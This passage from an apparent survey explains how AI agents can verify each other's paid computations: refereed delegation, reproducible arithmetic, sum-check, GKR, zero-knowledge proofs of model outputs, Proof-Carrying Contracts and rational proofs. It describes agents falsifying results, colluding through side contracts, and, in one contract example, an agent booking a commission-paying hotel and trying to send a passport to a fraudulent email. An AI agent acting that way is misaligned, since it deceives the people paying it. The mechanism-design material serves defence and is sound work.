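The main step of the proof explains the factor of 2 in the reward. Winning a dispute with a false report saves Alice at most $101 compared with being honest. Losing to a false report from Bob costs her at least $111, because she would have won with an honest run. Cheating can therefore benefit Alice only if she wins such disputes more often than Bob does, and the reverse holds for Bob, so cheating can't benefit both. In equilibrium, the client only compares two short reports and never runs a step.

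The mechanism allows Alice and Bob to talk, but it assumes that they can't make binding promises about money. This is a weak point on a blockchain, where agents can deploy programs that hold them to a side deal. Alice gains only $6 from betrayal, so a side contract that takes $7 from whoever starts a dispute would keep both of them lying. If one owner secretly controls both agents, they can lie together without a contract.

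Raising the reward would make betrayal more tempting but would also make a new fraud possible. If winning a dispute paid $1,000, Alice could do the run, Bob could lie on purpose, and they could split a profit of $899. Taking the reward from the loser's deposit would prevent this, but two agents who share their money could still submit matching lies, which only someone outside the deal could expose by repeating the run.

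### Who pays for the run

Refereed delegation makes the referee's work cheap, but the finding cost stays at $100. Using the Minimal Refereed Mechanism for every bracket would cost $210 to settle a $20 payment.

Kong and colleagues suggest that a client with many tasks should have only one agent do most of them. Suppose B commits to the record of its run with every claim, and a second agent repeats one claim in fifty at $105 each, an average of $2.10 a claim. That is about the same as an ordinary random audit, but this arrangement has an advantage when the two results differ. A mismatch alone shows only that at least one agent is wrong. To settle the dispute, Alves and colleagues have their committee repeat the entire run and clear the operator only by a two-thirds vote. A committee of five would cost $500 for the bracket, while a referee who checks a single step needs almost no computing.

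A cheaper referee doesn't make A's threat to dispute a claim more believable. In Schwartzbach's escrow design, the loser's wager had to cover the arbiter's $100 run. With a one-step referee, a wager of a few dollars would be enough. But a one-step referee relies on the challenger to know the truth, which Schwartzbach's arbiter finds out for itself. If B falsified a single step out of 2^40, a challenger who picked halves at random would reach that step about once in a trillion disputes. A would have to do the $100 run to have any real chance, and B knows this, so the verifier's dilemma is as bad as before.

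The method works best when somebody has already run the program for their own reasons, like the buyer who wants to put the bracket in an aircraft. That buyer could prove to an escrow program that B lied, for about a dollar and without a trusted expert. Two agents that have each already run a simulation could also bet $20 on its result. To use the Minimal Refereed Mechanism, they must either get the key before the run or keep their full records, since they can't compute the new root from the answer alone.

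### When honest machines disagree

Refereed delegation assumes that two honest runs produce identical records. As with random audits of AI models, this assumption fails if two processors add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds them in that order, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

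If A and B both ran the bracket program honestly on different processors, the search would lead the referee to the first step where their processors rounded differently. The referee would redo that step, agree with at most one of them, and take the other's deposit.

Verde, by Arun and colleagues, settles disputes over training or running neural networks. The referee finds the first training step where the two parties' records differ, then the first operator within that step where they differ. An operator is a basic operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and recomputing one takes roughly a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. Often the referee doesn't need to recompute anything, because it can tell from the hashes that one party used the wrong input or changed the structure of the network.

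To make the records match, Arun and colleagues wrote a library of operators, RepOps, that adds numbers in the same order on every processor. This prevents the hardware from using its fastest methods. They measured how much longer models took than with standard software:

| Model | Processor | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
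| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Even at the lowest of these figures, the $100 bracket run would cost $158. Every honest run would cost more, whether or not anyone disputed it. RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and one graphics processor at a time, whereas large models often use less precise numbers and many processors. Arun and colleagues leave payments and collusion to later work. If every party lies, Verde accepts one of the false results.

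Verde narrows a dispute to one operator, which is still too large for a referee on Ethereum, where programs have no built-in floating-point arithmetic. Conway and colleagues' opML breaks the disputed part down further, into low-level machine instructions, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Anchuri and colleagues narrow a dispute to one neuron, whose value is a weighted sum of earlier neurons' values passed through a fixed function. Because those inputs may come from many places in the network, the parties must agree on every earlier value, not just the previous one. Each entry in the record therefore includes a hash of everything before it, so the search always finds the first disagreement.

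Much recent work tries to make the same machine repeat itself exactly. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated runs of a language model on a graphics processor matched the first run word for word. A server usually handles several requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main cause in September 2025, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts. Several systems remove the effect:

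- *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at full speed, then replays it in groups of a fixed size and releases only the words that pass. The extra cost depends mostly on how many requests need exact repeatability.
- *Vosti* (2026) fixes the order of arithmetic for each word and uses machine-checked proofs to show that other requests can't change it.
- *BlockLock* (2026) also keeps a model's output identical whatever other requests the server is handling, under stated conditions.

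Vosti and BlockLock offer this guarantee only for a fixed model and set-up. Two agents that rely on them would need to specify the processor and software in their agreement, as Alves and colleagues do.

### Allowing for small differences

The alternative is to accept small differences. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how far each operator's results varied across four types of graphics processor and set the limits at three times the largest differences they saw. A challenger looks for the first part of the network where the claimed results fall outside these limits. Disputes took 11 to 13 rounds with two-way splits and about three with twelve-way splits, which they tested on only one model. Ordinary runs became 0.3 per cent slower.

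A cheater could exploit the tolerance, so Yao and colleagues tried to change models' answers while staying within the limits. They never succeeded, and no honest run in their tests led to a dispute. They also tried looser limits, calculated from the rules of computer arithmetic instead of measured. Against these, up to 2.4 per cent of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded. One advantage of the looser limits is that a claimant can prove to a program that its result falls within them. Applying the tighter limits requires a committee with an honest majority, though its members only have to repeat one operator.

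The challenger still does most of the computation. It has to run the model once to discover the problem, and the dispute then costs between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much as that run. If a run costs $100, the challenger would spend between $139 and $224 in total. Saved checkpoints could reduce the cost of the dispute but not the cost of the first run.

The bracket agreement is also harder to settle because it pays on a YES or NO. If the simulated stress comes very close to the cracking point, two machines that both run the simulation correctly may give different answers, even with every step inside the limits. The parties could name one type of machine as the standard, or agree to cancel the deal when the result is that close. Rounding differences may also matter more in a ten-year simulation than in a neural network. Yao and colleagues found that these differences did not build up through the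 networks they tested, but in a simulation where each moment depends on the last, a small difference can grow.

### Comparing two models with one experiment

Some conditions depend on an average over many expensive facts. Suppose two sellers each offer A a program that quickly predicts whether a bracket will crack, and A wants to buy the more accurate one. Checking a single prediction takes a $100 simulation. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study such choices in *Refereed Learning*. In their example, a researcher compares two AI models that predict how proteins interact, and testing a prediction requires laboratory work.

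In the simplest version, A picks 1,000 designs at random and asks both sellers for the true result of each. If their lists match, A uses them to score the two programs. If the lists differ, A runs the simulation for one design on which they differ, then trusts the whole list of the seller who was right. A spends $100 on one run instead of $100,000 on all 1,000. This relies on at least one seller being honest, because if both lists contain lies, A may trust a list that is wrong about other designs.

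A random sample is little help if the two programs almost always agree. Suppose there are 2^40 possible designs and the programs give different predictions for only 1,000 of them. A random sample of 1,000 designs would almost certainly include none of those. A needs a sample of only the designs on which the programs differ, but the sellers might leave out the ones that make their own program look bad.

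Canetti, Linder and Wagaman solve this by repeatedly splitting a sum into two parts. One seller states how many differences there are in total and how many are in each half of the list of designs. If the total is false, the figure for at least one half must be false too, and the other seller says which. They split that half the same way, and after 40 rounds only one design is left. A can check the claim about that design by running both prediction programs on it. A uses totals confirmed this way to draw a fair sample of the differences. The sellers then report the true results for that sample, and A needs at most one $100 simulation to settle any disagreement.

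With high probability, A ends up with a program whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. A can make ε arbitrarily small by using a larger sample. If the measure of error counts some mistakes more than others, the guarantee weakens to 3 + ε times.

But the sellers may have to run both programs on every possible design to count the differences. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman prove that no general method can avoid this kind of computation, although some special cases need much less, such as when each program depends on only a few known features of the design. If one prediction costs a hundredth of a cent, running a single program on all 2^40 designs would cost about $110 million.

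## Proofs that cost less to check than the computation

Refereed delegation needs a second agent that has done the same run. B could settle its claim alone if it could give A evidence that costs far less than $100 to check. A factor of a large number is evidence of this kind, but the bracket run outputs only YES. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have found ways to produce such evidence for almost any computation. In all of them, B fixes its answer before anyone chooses at random what to check.

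### Checking a product by tossing coins

Most of the computation in running a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check the product of two matrices without repeating the multiplication.

Suppose matrix M has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix N has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). B claims that M × N has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50. A tosses a coin for each column, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

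1. A gets two heads, so its test column is (1, 1).
2. N times (1, 1) is (5 + 6, 7 + 8), or (11, 15).
3. M times (11, 15) is (11 + 30, 33 + 60), or (41, 93).
4. B's product times (1, 1) is (19 + 22, 43 + 51), or (41, 94).
5. The results differ, so B's product is wrong.

If the second coin had come up tails, A would have multiplied the wrong number by 0 and missed the error, so A catches this error half the time. A catches any other wrong product at least half the time. If all the other coins stay fixed, switching the coin for a wrong entry's column from heads to tails changes the two sides of the comparison by different amounts, so the sides can match for at most one of the two outcomes.

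After twenty rounds of coin flips, a wrong product has less than a one in a million chance of passing. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of checking takes at most three million. Even a single round is useful if B has posted a deposit. By the earlier formula, a check that catches half of all lies needs a deposit of only $20, and this one takes little enough computation to run on every claim.

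A must toss the coins after B has fixed its answer. If B knew the test column would be (1, 0), it could write anything in the second column of its answer.

### Sum-check

Freivalds's method checks only matrix products. *Sum-check*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, checks any long sum whose terms are values of a polynomial. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a series of rounds, each of which removes one variable.

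Let h(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y + 1. B claims that the four values of h with x and y equal to 0 or 1 add up to 13. The values are 1, 2, 3 and 7, so the claim is true. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that numbers return to 0 after 100.

1. B adds h(x, 0) and h(x, 1), leaving x open, and sends the result, 7x + 3.
2. A checks that this gives 13 in total for x = 0 and x = 1, which it does (3 + 10). A then picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5, for which B's formula gives 38.
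3. B must now show that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) is 38. It sends h(5, y), which is 16y + 11.
4. A checks that 11 + 27 is 38 and picks a random y, say 4. B's formula gives 75.
5. A works out h(5, 4) for itself and also gets 75, so it accepts.

Suppose B had claimed 14. The true formula in step 1 doesn't add up to 14, so B must send a false one, such as 6x + 4. The two formulas are different straight lines, so they agree at no more than one point, which here is x = 1. At x = 5 the false formula gives 34 instead of 38, so B must now defend another false claim. B could send 12y + 11, which adds up to 34, but at y = 4 it gives 59 and A's own calculation gives 75. B avoids detection only if A picks a crossing point in one of the two rounds, which has a chance of at most 2 in 101. Real systems choose from a much larger range of numbers, which makes the chance far smaller.

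Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 2^40 terms takes 40 rounds. A does a little arithmetic in each round and evaluates h once, at the end.

### From one sum to a whole computation

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum used sum-check to verify whole computations. They called their method "interactive proofs for muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, because its prover needs only moderately more time than the computation itself. Earlier theorists had assumed a prover with unlimited computing power, which one paper named Merlin (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*).

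The Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum (GKR) protocol arranges a computation in layers of additions and multiplications, and then works backwards from the output:

1. B states the output. The protocol treats the results in each layer as values of a polynomial, which also has values at points that match no actual result. A picks a random point and works out the output polynomial there.
2. This value equals a long sum over pairs of results in the layer below. A selector in each term is 1 if the computation combines that pair and 0 if it doesn't. A and B run sum-check on the sum.
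3. Sum-check ends with a question about the lower layer's polynomial at two random points. B answers, A merges the two answers into a single claim, and they repeat the process one layer down.
4. The lowest layer is the input, which A already has, so A can check the last claim itself.

If the output is false, B must therefore make a false claim about every layer until one contradicts the input, unless B is lucky with A's random choices. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, bounds the chance of such luck for circuits that add, multiply and cube numbers. With 40 layers that each read a billion values, and A choosing from 2^124 numbers, a false output has less than one chance in 10^33 of passing. Kim also points out that if the circuit lacks one of the checks it should contain, the protocol always proves a weaker statement than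 the parties intended. The bound doesn't cover this error.

A's work grows with the number of layers, so the protocol saves the most work on wide, shallow computations. It would suit a simulation that updates a million pieces of the bracket at each moment fairly well. The protocol would save nothing on the procedure that squares a number and adds 1 a million times, because each layer contains only one number. B can avoid this limit by committing in advance to a complete record of its run. A then only needs to check that each entry follows from the one before, and it can check all the entries in parallel instead of in order.

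### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

A single false entry is hard to find in an ordinary record. When B falsified one of the bracket's hundred stretches, A had a 2 per cent chance of finding it by checking two. A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is a record rewritten so that one false entry causes errors almost everywhere.

Suppose the record has 100 entries. Exactly one polynomial of degree 99 or less has those entries as its values at the points 1 to 100, and B writes out the polynomial's values at 10,000 points. Two different polynomials of degree 99 or less agree at no more than 99 points, so changing one entry of the record changes at least 9,901 of the 10,000 values.

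A has no correct copy of the record, so it has to test the record against the rules of the computation. Suppose each entry should be the square of the previous one plus 1. B supplies a second polynomial, which has to satisfy an equation with the first at every point. Such a polynomial exists only if all 99 steps follow the rule. If any step breaks it, the two sides of the equation agree at no more than 198 of the 10,000 points, so checking one random point reveals the error at least 98 per cent of the time. A also needs further random checks to confirm that B's values come from polynomials of low degree.

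The *PCP theorem*, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved in 1992, is much more general. A prover can rewrite any proof that a computer can check in reasonable time so that the checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The rewritten proof of a true statement always passes. If the statement is false, anything B offers as a proof fails at least half the time, and A can repeat the check to make the chance of error as small as it likes.

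### Short proofs without a conversation

The rewritten proof is longer than the original record, so sending it would take more communication than sending the record itself. If B kept the proof and only answered questions about it, B could invent each answer to suit the question. In 1992 Joe Kilian solved this problem with a Merkle tree, which refereed delegation also uses to commit the parties to their records. B publishes the root of the tree, A asks for a few entries of the proof, and B reveals them with the hashes that connect them to the root.

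A and B still have to exchange messages, which is awkward if B wants to convince thirty buyers or an escrow program. Silvio Micali removed the exchange in 1994 with an idea that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had published in 1986. In the *Fiat–Shamir* method, a hash replaces A's random choices:

1. B builds the tree and finds its root.
2. B hashes the root together with its claim and uses the output to determine which entries to reveal.
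3. B sends the root, those entries and their connecting hashes.
4. Anyone can recompute the hash, confirm that B revealed the right entries, and check them.

B can't predict the hash before fixing the root, so it can't prepare a false proof that is correct only in the places that get checked. The same method works for sum-check if each random number is a hash of everything B has sent so far. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses this method to produce proofs of constant size for a version of the DeepSeek language model.

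But a hashed proof lets B retry in private. If a false proof had a one in a million chance of passing, B could change some detail and repeat the hash a million times, which might take a computer only seconds. An error rate of one in a million is low enough in a live exchange, where B gets one attempt and can lose its deposit, but a hashed proof needs a rate nearer to one in 2^100. The proof also depends on a sound hash function, and researchers sometimes find weaknesses in deployed cryptography. When the hash function is sound, the only known practical attacks use programs written specifically to fool the hashing step.

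Many of these systems can also produce *zero-knowledge* proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true. B might use one to prove that a design passes the simulation before letting A see it.

### What a proof costs now

Checking a proof now takes few resources, but producing one still takes far more than running the computation itself. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) trace this to several causes in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Neural networks run on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. A proof must also account for every intermediate value. To prove one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters, a system allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, one layer at a time.

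The fastest recent systems have made it affordable to prove that a large language model produced a given output. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved that a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had given a particular 16-token reply to a long prompt. Tokens are word fragments, and the prompt and reply together came to 4,096. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, about 50 times as long as running the model, and cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The table compares Solberg's results with those that Anchuri and colleagues measured for an older system, zkLLM.

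| System and model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |

The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025), published a year before Sable, called such proofs impractical and cited a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's system needs 0.023 seconds per token, counting prompt tokens, for a model more than four times as large. Not every system is this fast. Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a calculation that ran in 94.55 milliseconds, about 1,560 times as long. They made proving up to 6.84 times faster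 by splitting the proof into parts that many processors could work on at once.

Sable's proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This removes the rounding differences that can give two machines different results even when both run the model correctly, but it also slightly changes the model. The whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. Two agents who want to use such a proof should therefore name the whole-number version in their agreement.

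Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that companies don't serve these whole-number versions to customers. Song also says that FlashProve, Anthropic's system, takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a commercial set-up takes to process the same text. Song's alternative checks randomly chosen parts of the original computation and allows for rounding. It requires less work, but at its default settings it can accept a response even if nearly half of the computation is wrong. Reducing that to a tenth takes more than six times as many samples. Song's method may catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it wouldn't catch a B who falsified one stretch of the bracket run.

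For general programs, the usual tool is a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains that it lays out the run as a table with one row for each tick of a simulated processor, then proves that every row follows from the one before. The cost therefore grows with the number of ticks. Some measurements show how widely the results vary:

- In *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), proving made up 99.6 per cent of the total running time, or about 250 times as much as everything else. Checking took between 0.04 and 0.73 seconds.
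- *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proves that a program came from particular source code. The proofs ranged from 0.2 to 114 megabytes, but checking took 48 seconds for the smallest program and only 69 for the largest.
- In *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026), one part of the program took 17 per cent of the ordinary running time but 74 per cent of the zkVM's ticks. Running time is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a proof.

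The last of these systems also shrinks its proof from 222,668 bytes to 260 by using a second proof system, which produces smaller proofs, to prove that the first proof is valid. The small proof is practical to check in an Ethereum program, but the large one is not. Solberg has built only part of a similar second stage for Sable. For now, Sable's proofs are better suited to an auditor with an ordinary computer than to a smart contract.

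### When a proof is worth paying for

If proving the bracket run cost 50 times as much as the run itself, as it does for Solberg's language model, the proof would cost $5,000. A general-purpose zkVM would probably cost more. B would not spend that to collect $20, even if it had already done the run for its own purposes. One proof can serve any number of buyers, but B would need 250 buyers at $20 each to cover the expense.

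Asking for the proof only occasionally doesn't help much. If each proof costs $5,000 and the deposit is tied up for a week, the formula for random audits gives a best rate of one claim in 500, with a deposit of $9,980 and an average cost of $19.98 a claim. Rerunning the computation at random instead costs an average of $2.81 a claim.

A proof makes a $20 agreement workable if B already knows the answer and proving and checking together cost less than $20. If B has to run the computation just for the agreement, that cost counts too. The proof should also be cheaper than the alternatives. A buyer who can repeat the computation has no reason to pay 50 times the cost of doing so for a proof, so proofs are most useful when the checker can't run the computation, when the inputs are secret, or when thousands of strangers each want to check the result. They also suit an agent with no reputation and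 no money for a deposit, because a valid proof is just as good from a stranger and needs no challenge period.

Suppose A and B agree that A will pay $20 for a logo if a particular language model approves it. Running a model of the size Solberg tested costs about an eighth of a cent and proving the result costs about 6 cents, so either is easily affordable. A should run the model itself if it can. If the escrow program has to check whether the model approved the logo but can't run the model, B can supply a proof, as long as the proof is small enough for the program to verify.

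### Formal proofs of mathematical statements

A cryptographic proof shows that one particular run gave one particular answer. A *formal proof* sets out a general argument. It can cover infinitely many cases at once, without the small chance of error that random choices introduce into a cryptographic proof.

A formal proof can also save the parties from doing the computation at all. A party who sees why the million rounds of squaring and adding 1 must end on an odd number can prove it in a few lines of Lean. Checking those lines takes a moment, while a zkVM would have to prove every round.

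In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version in Lean (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the other. According to the conjecture, it is extremely hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. It implies that for many optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than the standard approximations is just as hard.

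Suppose two agents had bet $20 on the conjecture in 2025. With an ordinary written proof, they would have needed experts to settle the bet, and Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. With the Lean version, the agents only need to run the checker. Mathematicians have relied on Lean this way before. According to Lean (2026), Peter Scholze still had small doubts about one of his own proofs in 2020 and challenged others to formalise it. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections, without fully understanding the argument.

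The agents need to understand the statement being proved, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement. The agreement should contain the exact statement in Lean, with its definitions, and list the assumptions that a proof may use. It also needs a deadline and a default outcome, because finding a proof may take decades and some statements can be neither proved nor disproved.

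### Contracts that require a proof for every action

A formal proof can also control what an agent does while it works. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent must prove that each action respects its contract before acting.

The contract contains clauses that must hold at all times, a goal that releases the payment, and terms for ending the contract if the goal isn't met. In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit up to €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agency earns €300, held in escrow, when the hotels are booked and the visa has arrived. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

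The agent runs inside the *Airlock*, a sealed program that holds the escrow and the passport. Before signing, both sides use the secure processor's attestation to check which software the Airlock is running. The agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use one of the contract's tools, such as "book" or "send passport". Each request goes through the same steps:

1. The agent names a tool and the details, and attaches a proof in Lean.
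2. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to show. In every situation consistent with what the agent can see, every possible effect of the action must comply with the clauses, including effects that occur halfway through.
3. A small checking program tests the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

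For instance, once the agent has committed €900, it can prove that another booking with a maximum charge of €1,100 stays within the budget. It can't prove this for a maximum of €1,150, because that booking could exceed the budget. The proof must also allow for changes that may happen while the Airlock checks it.

In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the Airlock refuses. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. Later, a fraudulent email asks for the passport, and the Airlock blocks the agent's attempt to send it. The Airlock doesn't have to recognise the conflict of interest or the fraud, because neither action has a valid proof. When the agent finally proves that it has met the goal, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family, so the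 family can't hold the agency's money hostage as a buyer can in a double-deposit escrow.

Their main theorems give four guarantees:

- The clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract to its end, whatever requests and false proofs the agent submits. The contract starts in a state that complies, and each later action, whether by the agent or the Airlock, preserves compliance.
- A standard contract can end in only one way. It never starts, it pays out from a state in which the goal holds, or it terminates on the agreed grounds.
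- The protection extends from the Airlock's records to the real world, provided that the records are accurate and the clauses cover what the parties care about.
- All this is true for any agent, however malicious, if the Airlock isolates it. If the contract has a deadline and has started, payment or termination begins by then.

The parties no longer have to trust the agent, but they still have to trust that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as specified, and that its routines for starting and supervising the contract are safe. The tool descriptions must also include everything that could happen when the agent uses the tools. If a payment service can add a fee that its description leaves out, the agent can exceed the budget even with a valid proof.

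The clauses can also be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest reusable templates and AI agents that look for such gaps before anyone signs. They also leave open how often agents could find the proofs in time and at a reasonable cost. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, even if the action would be harmless. The guarantees therefore protect the family from a bad booking but don't ensure it gets a holiday.

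For the bracket, the goal would be that the program outputs YES. B could prove this in Lean by working through the whole run, but that would cost far more than $100. The Airlock could instead run the program and record the result, for $100 plus the overhead of a secure processor. Proof-Carrying Contracts would stop either side from cheating at settlement, but wouldn't make the answer cheaper to get. They are better suited to goals already on record, such as a confirmed booking.

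### What a proof can't supply

A proof can show that the simulation outputs YES, but not that a metal bracket will last ten years. The program might model the metal badly, or the factory might use a weaker alloy. A digital signature can prove that a hotel confirmed a booking on Monday, but the room may be gone by Friday. Someone has to report such facts, and the parties have to decide whether to believe the report.

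Judgements also have to come from outside the proof. When they signed the travel contract, both sides chose a language model to rate the hotels. A proof can show that the model gave a hotel an 8, but not that the hotel deserved it.

Proving that something doesn't exist is sometimes possible but often takes too much computation. Suppose B claims that no 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another. If B could search every group, it could produce a cryptographic proof that the search had found nothing, and A could check that proof quickly. But the search is far beyond any computer, and producing the proof would take many times longer. Theorists have known since around 1990 that an interactive proof exists even for a claim like this, but the known methods need a prover with unlimited computing power.

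Outside mathematics, there may be no evidence that something is absent. For example, Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a database query timing out doesn't show that the database has no matching record.

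## Paying outside reporters by scores, agreement and votes

A and B can also ask an outside reporter with no share in the $20, such as a computer for hire, a forecaster, a crowd of voters or an AI model. Neither agent can afford to check the answer in full, so they have to pay the reporter in a way that makes telling the truth most profitable.

### A score that favours the truth

Weather forecasting has long had payments of this kind. Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters earn the most on average by stating the probability they believe. Glenn Brier published a well-known rule based on squared errors in 1950. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) used it to pay for computations.

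Azar and Micali's main example is a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. The payer wants to know how many of the 2^n possible assignments of values make the formula true. The reporter states this number as a share, q, of all assignments, and the payer then tests one assignment at random. Slightly rearranged, their payment rule gives the reporter 2 − 2(1 − q)² dollars if that assignment makes the formula true and 2 − 2q² dollars if it doesn't.

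For example, the formula "(x or y) and z" is true for three of its eight assignments. The reporter's pay depends on its answer as follows:

| Reported share | Pay if the random assignment works | Pay if it doesn't | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/8 | $0.88 | $1.88 | $1.50 |
| 3/8 (true) | $1.22 | $1.72 | $1.53 |
| 4/8 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 8/8 | $2.00 | $0.00 | $0.75 |

To see that the truth always pays best, let p be the true share. The random assignment works with probability p, so the average pay is

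2 − 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(q − p)².

The reporter controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and reduces the pay otherwise.

Sum-check could verify the same count, but it takes a round of messages for every variable. Here the reporter sends one number and the payer tries one assignment. Azar and Micali prove that a single message is enough for every counting problem of this type, but the payer never learns whether the answer was right. Azar told MIT News that a cheat gets caught in an ordinary interactive proof, but in a rational proof, "if you cheat, you get less money."

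### How much less money

Suppose each of forty conditions, such as heat or vibration, may be present or absent during a bracket's life, and A wants to know the share of the 2^40 combinations in which the bracket would survive. If each test costs a hundredth of a cent, testing every combination would cost about $110 million. A reporter whose count is off by one loses 2 × 2^(−80) dollars on average, which is less than two trillionths of a trillionth of a dollar. The maximum payment would have to exceed $10^22 for that mistake to cost the reporter one cent.

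No reporter would do the full count for this payment. If it tests m random combinations and reports the share that survive, it loses at most 1/(2m) dollars on average. When the true share is near one half, the most profitable number of tests is 71, which cost 0.7 cents and leave a typical error of six percentage points. A could run those 71 tests itself instead of paying a reporter up to $2 for them.

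A reporter can also get paid without doing any work. The table shows that an answer of one half earns $1.50 whatever the truth is, so a reporter could give that answer to a thousand questions and collect $1,500. A could subtract $1.50 from every payment, but then a full and honest count would earn at most 50 cents, and the reporter would need a deposit to cover possible losses.

A reporter asked several questions in a row might also lie early on to earn more later. Azar and Micali prevent this by making all the later payments add up to less than the smallest loss from a lie now. Even with three variables, the second answer earns only 1/65 as much as the first, and the third earns 1/4,225 as much as the first.

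### Attempts to make lying cost more

Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, design payments for reporters who ignore tiny losses. A *utility gap* of u means that a wrong answer costs the reporter more than 1/u of the payer's budget, so a smaller u guarantees a larger penalty. Chen et al. prove that, for payers with little memory, the smallest achievable u grows with the number of questions of the form "does a solution exist?" needed to solve the problem. Many scheduling and routing problems need only a few such questions, so a wrong answer can cost the reporter a fixed share of the budget however large the problem is.

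The budget must still be large compared with the cost of the work. If u is 10 and finding the answer costs $100, the payer must set aside $1,000 for the guaranteed loss from a wrong answer to cover that cost. The bracket agreement needed the same amount in escrow for a 2 per cent audit.

Another method checks a computation along one random path. The reporter states the output and the two values that produced it. The payer checks that last operation, picks one of the two values at random and asks what produced it, and so on back to the original input. If the output is false but the operation is correct, at least one of the two values must be false, so the payer has at least a one-half chance of picking a false value at each layer. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes ten layers, so the payer has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false total. With forty layers, that minimum falls to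 about one in a trillion, and the bracket simulation has far more layers than that.

Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro (2024), in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, combine this method with cryptography that limits how a reporter can cheat. They describe the result as the first practical system of its kind for general computations. The payer reads only a few places in the input, which helps when the input is a huge file stored elsewhere. But they aimed only to keep the reporter's expenses level with those of the best cryptographic proofs. For the bracket, checking a proof was already cheap, and the obstacle was the $5,000 needed to produce it. They also prove that, without such cryptography, no short rational proof of a claim that a solution exists can make lying noticeably costly.

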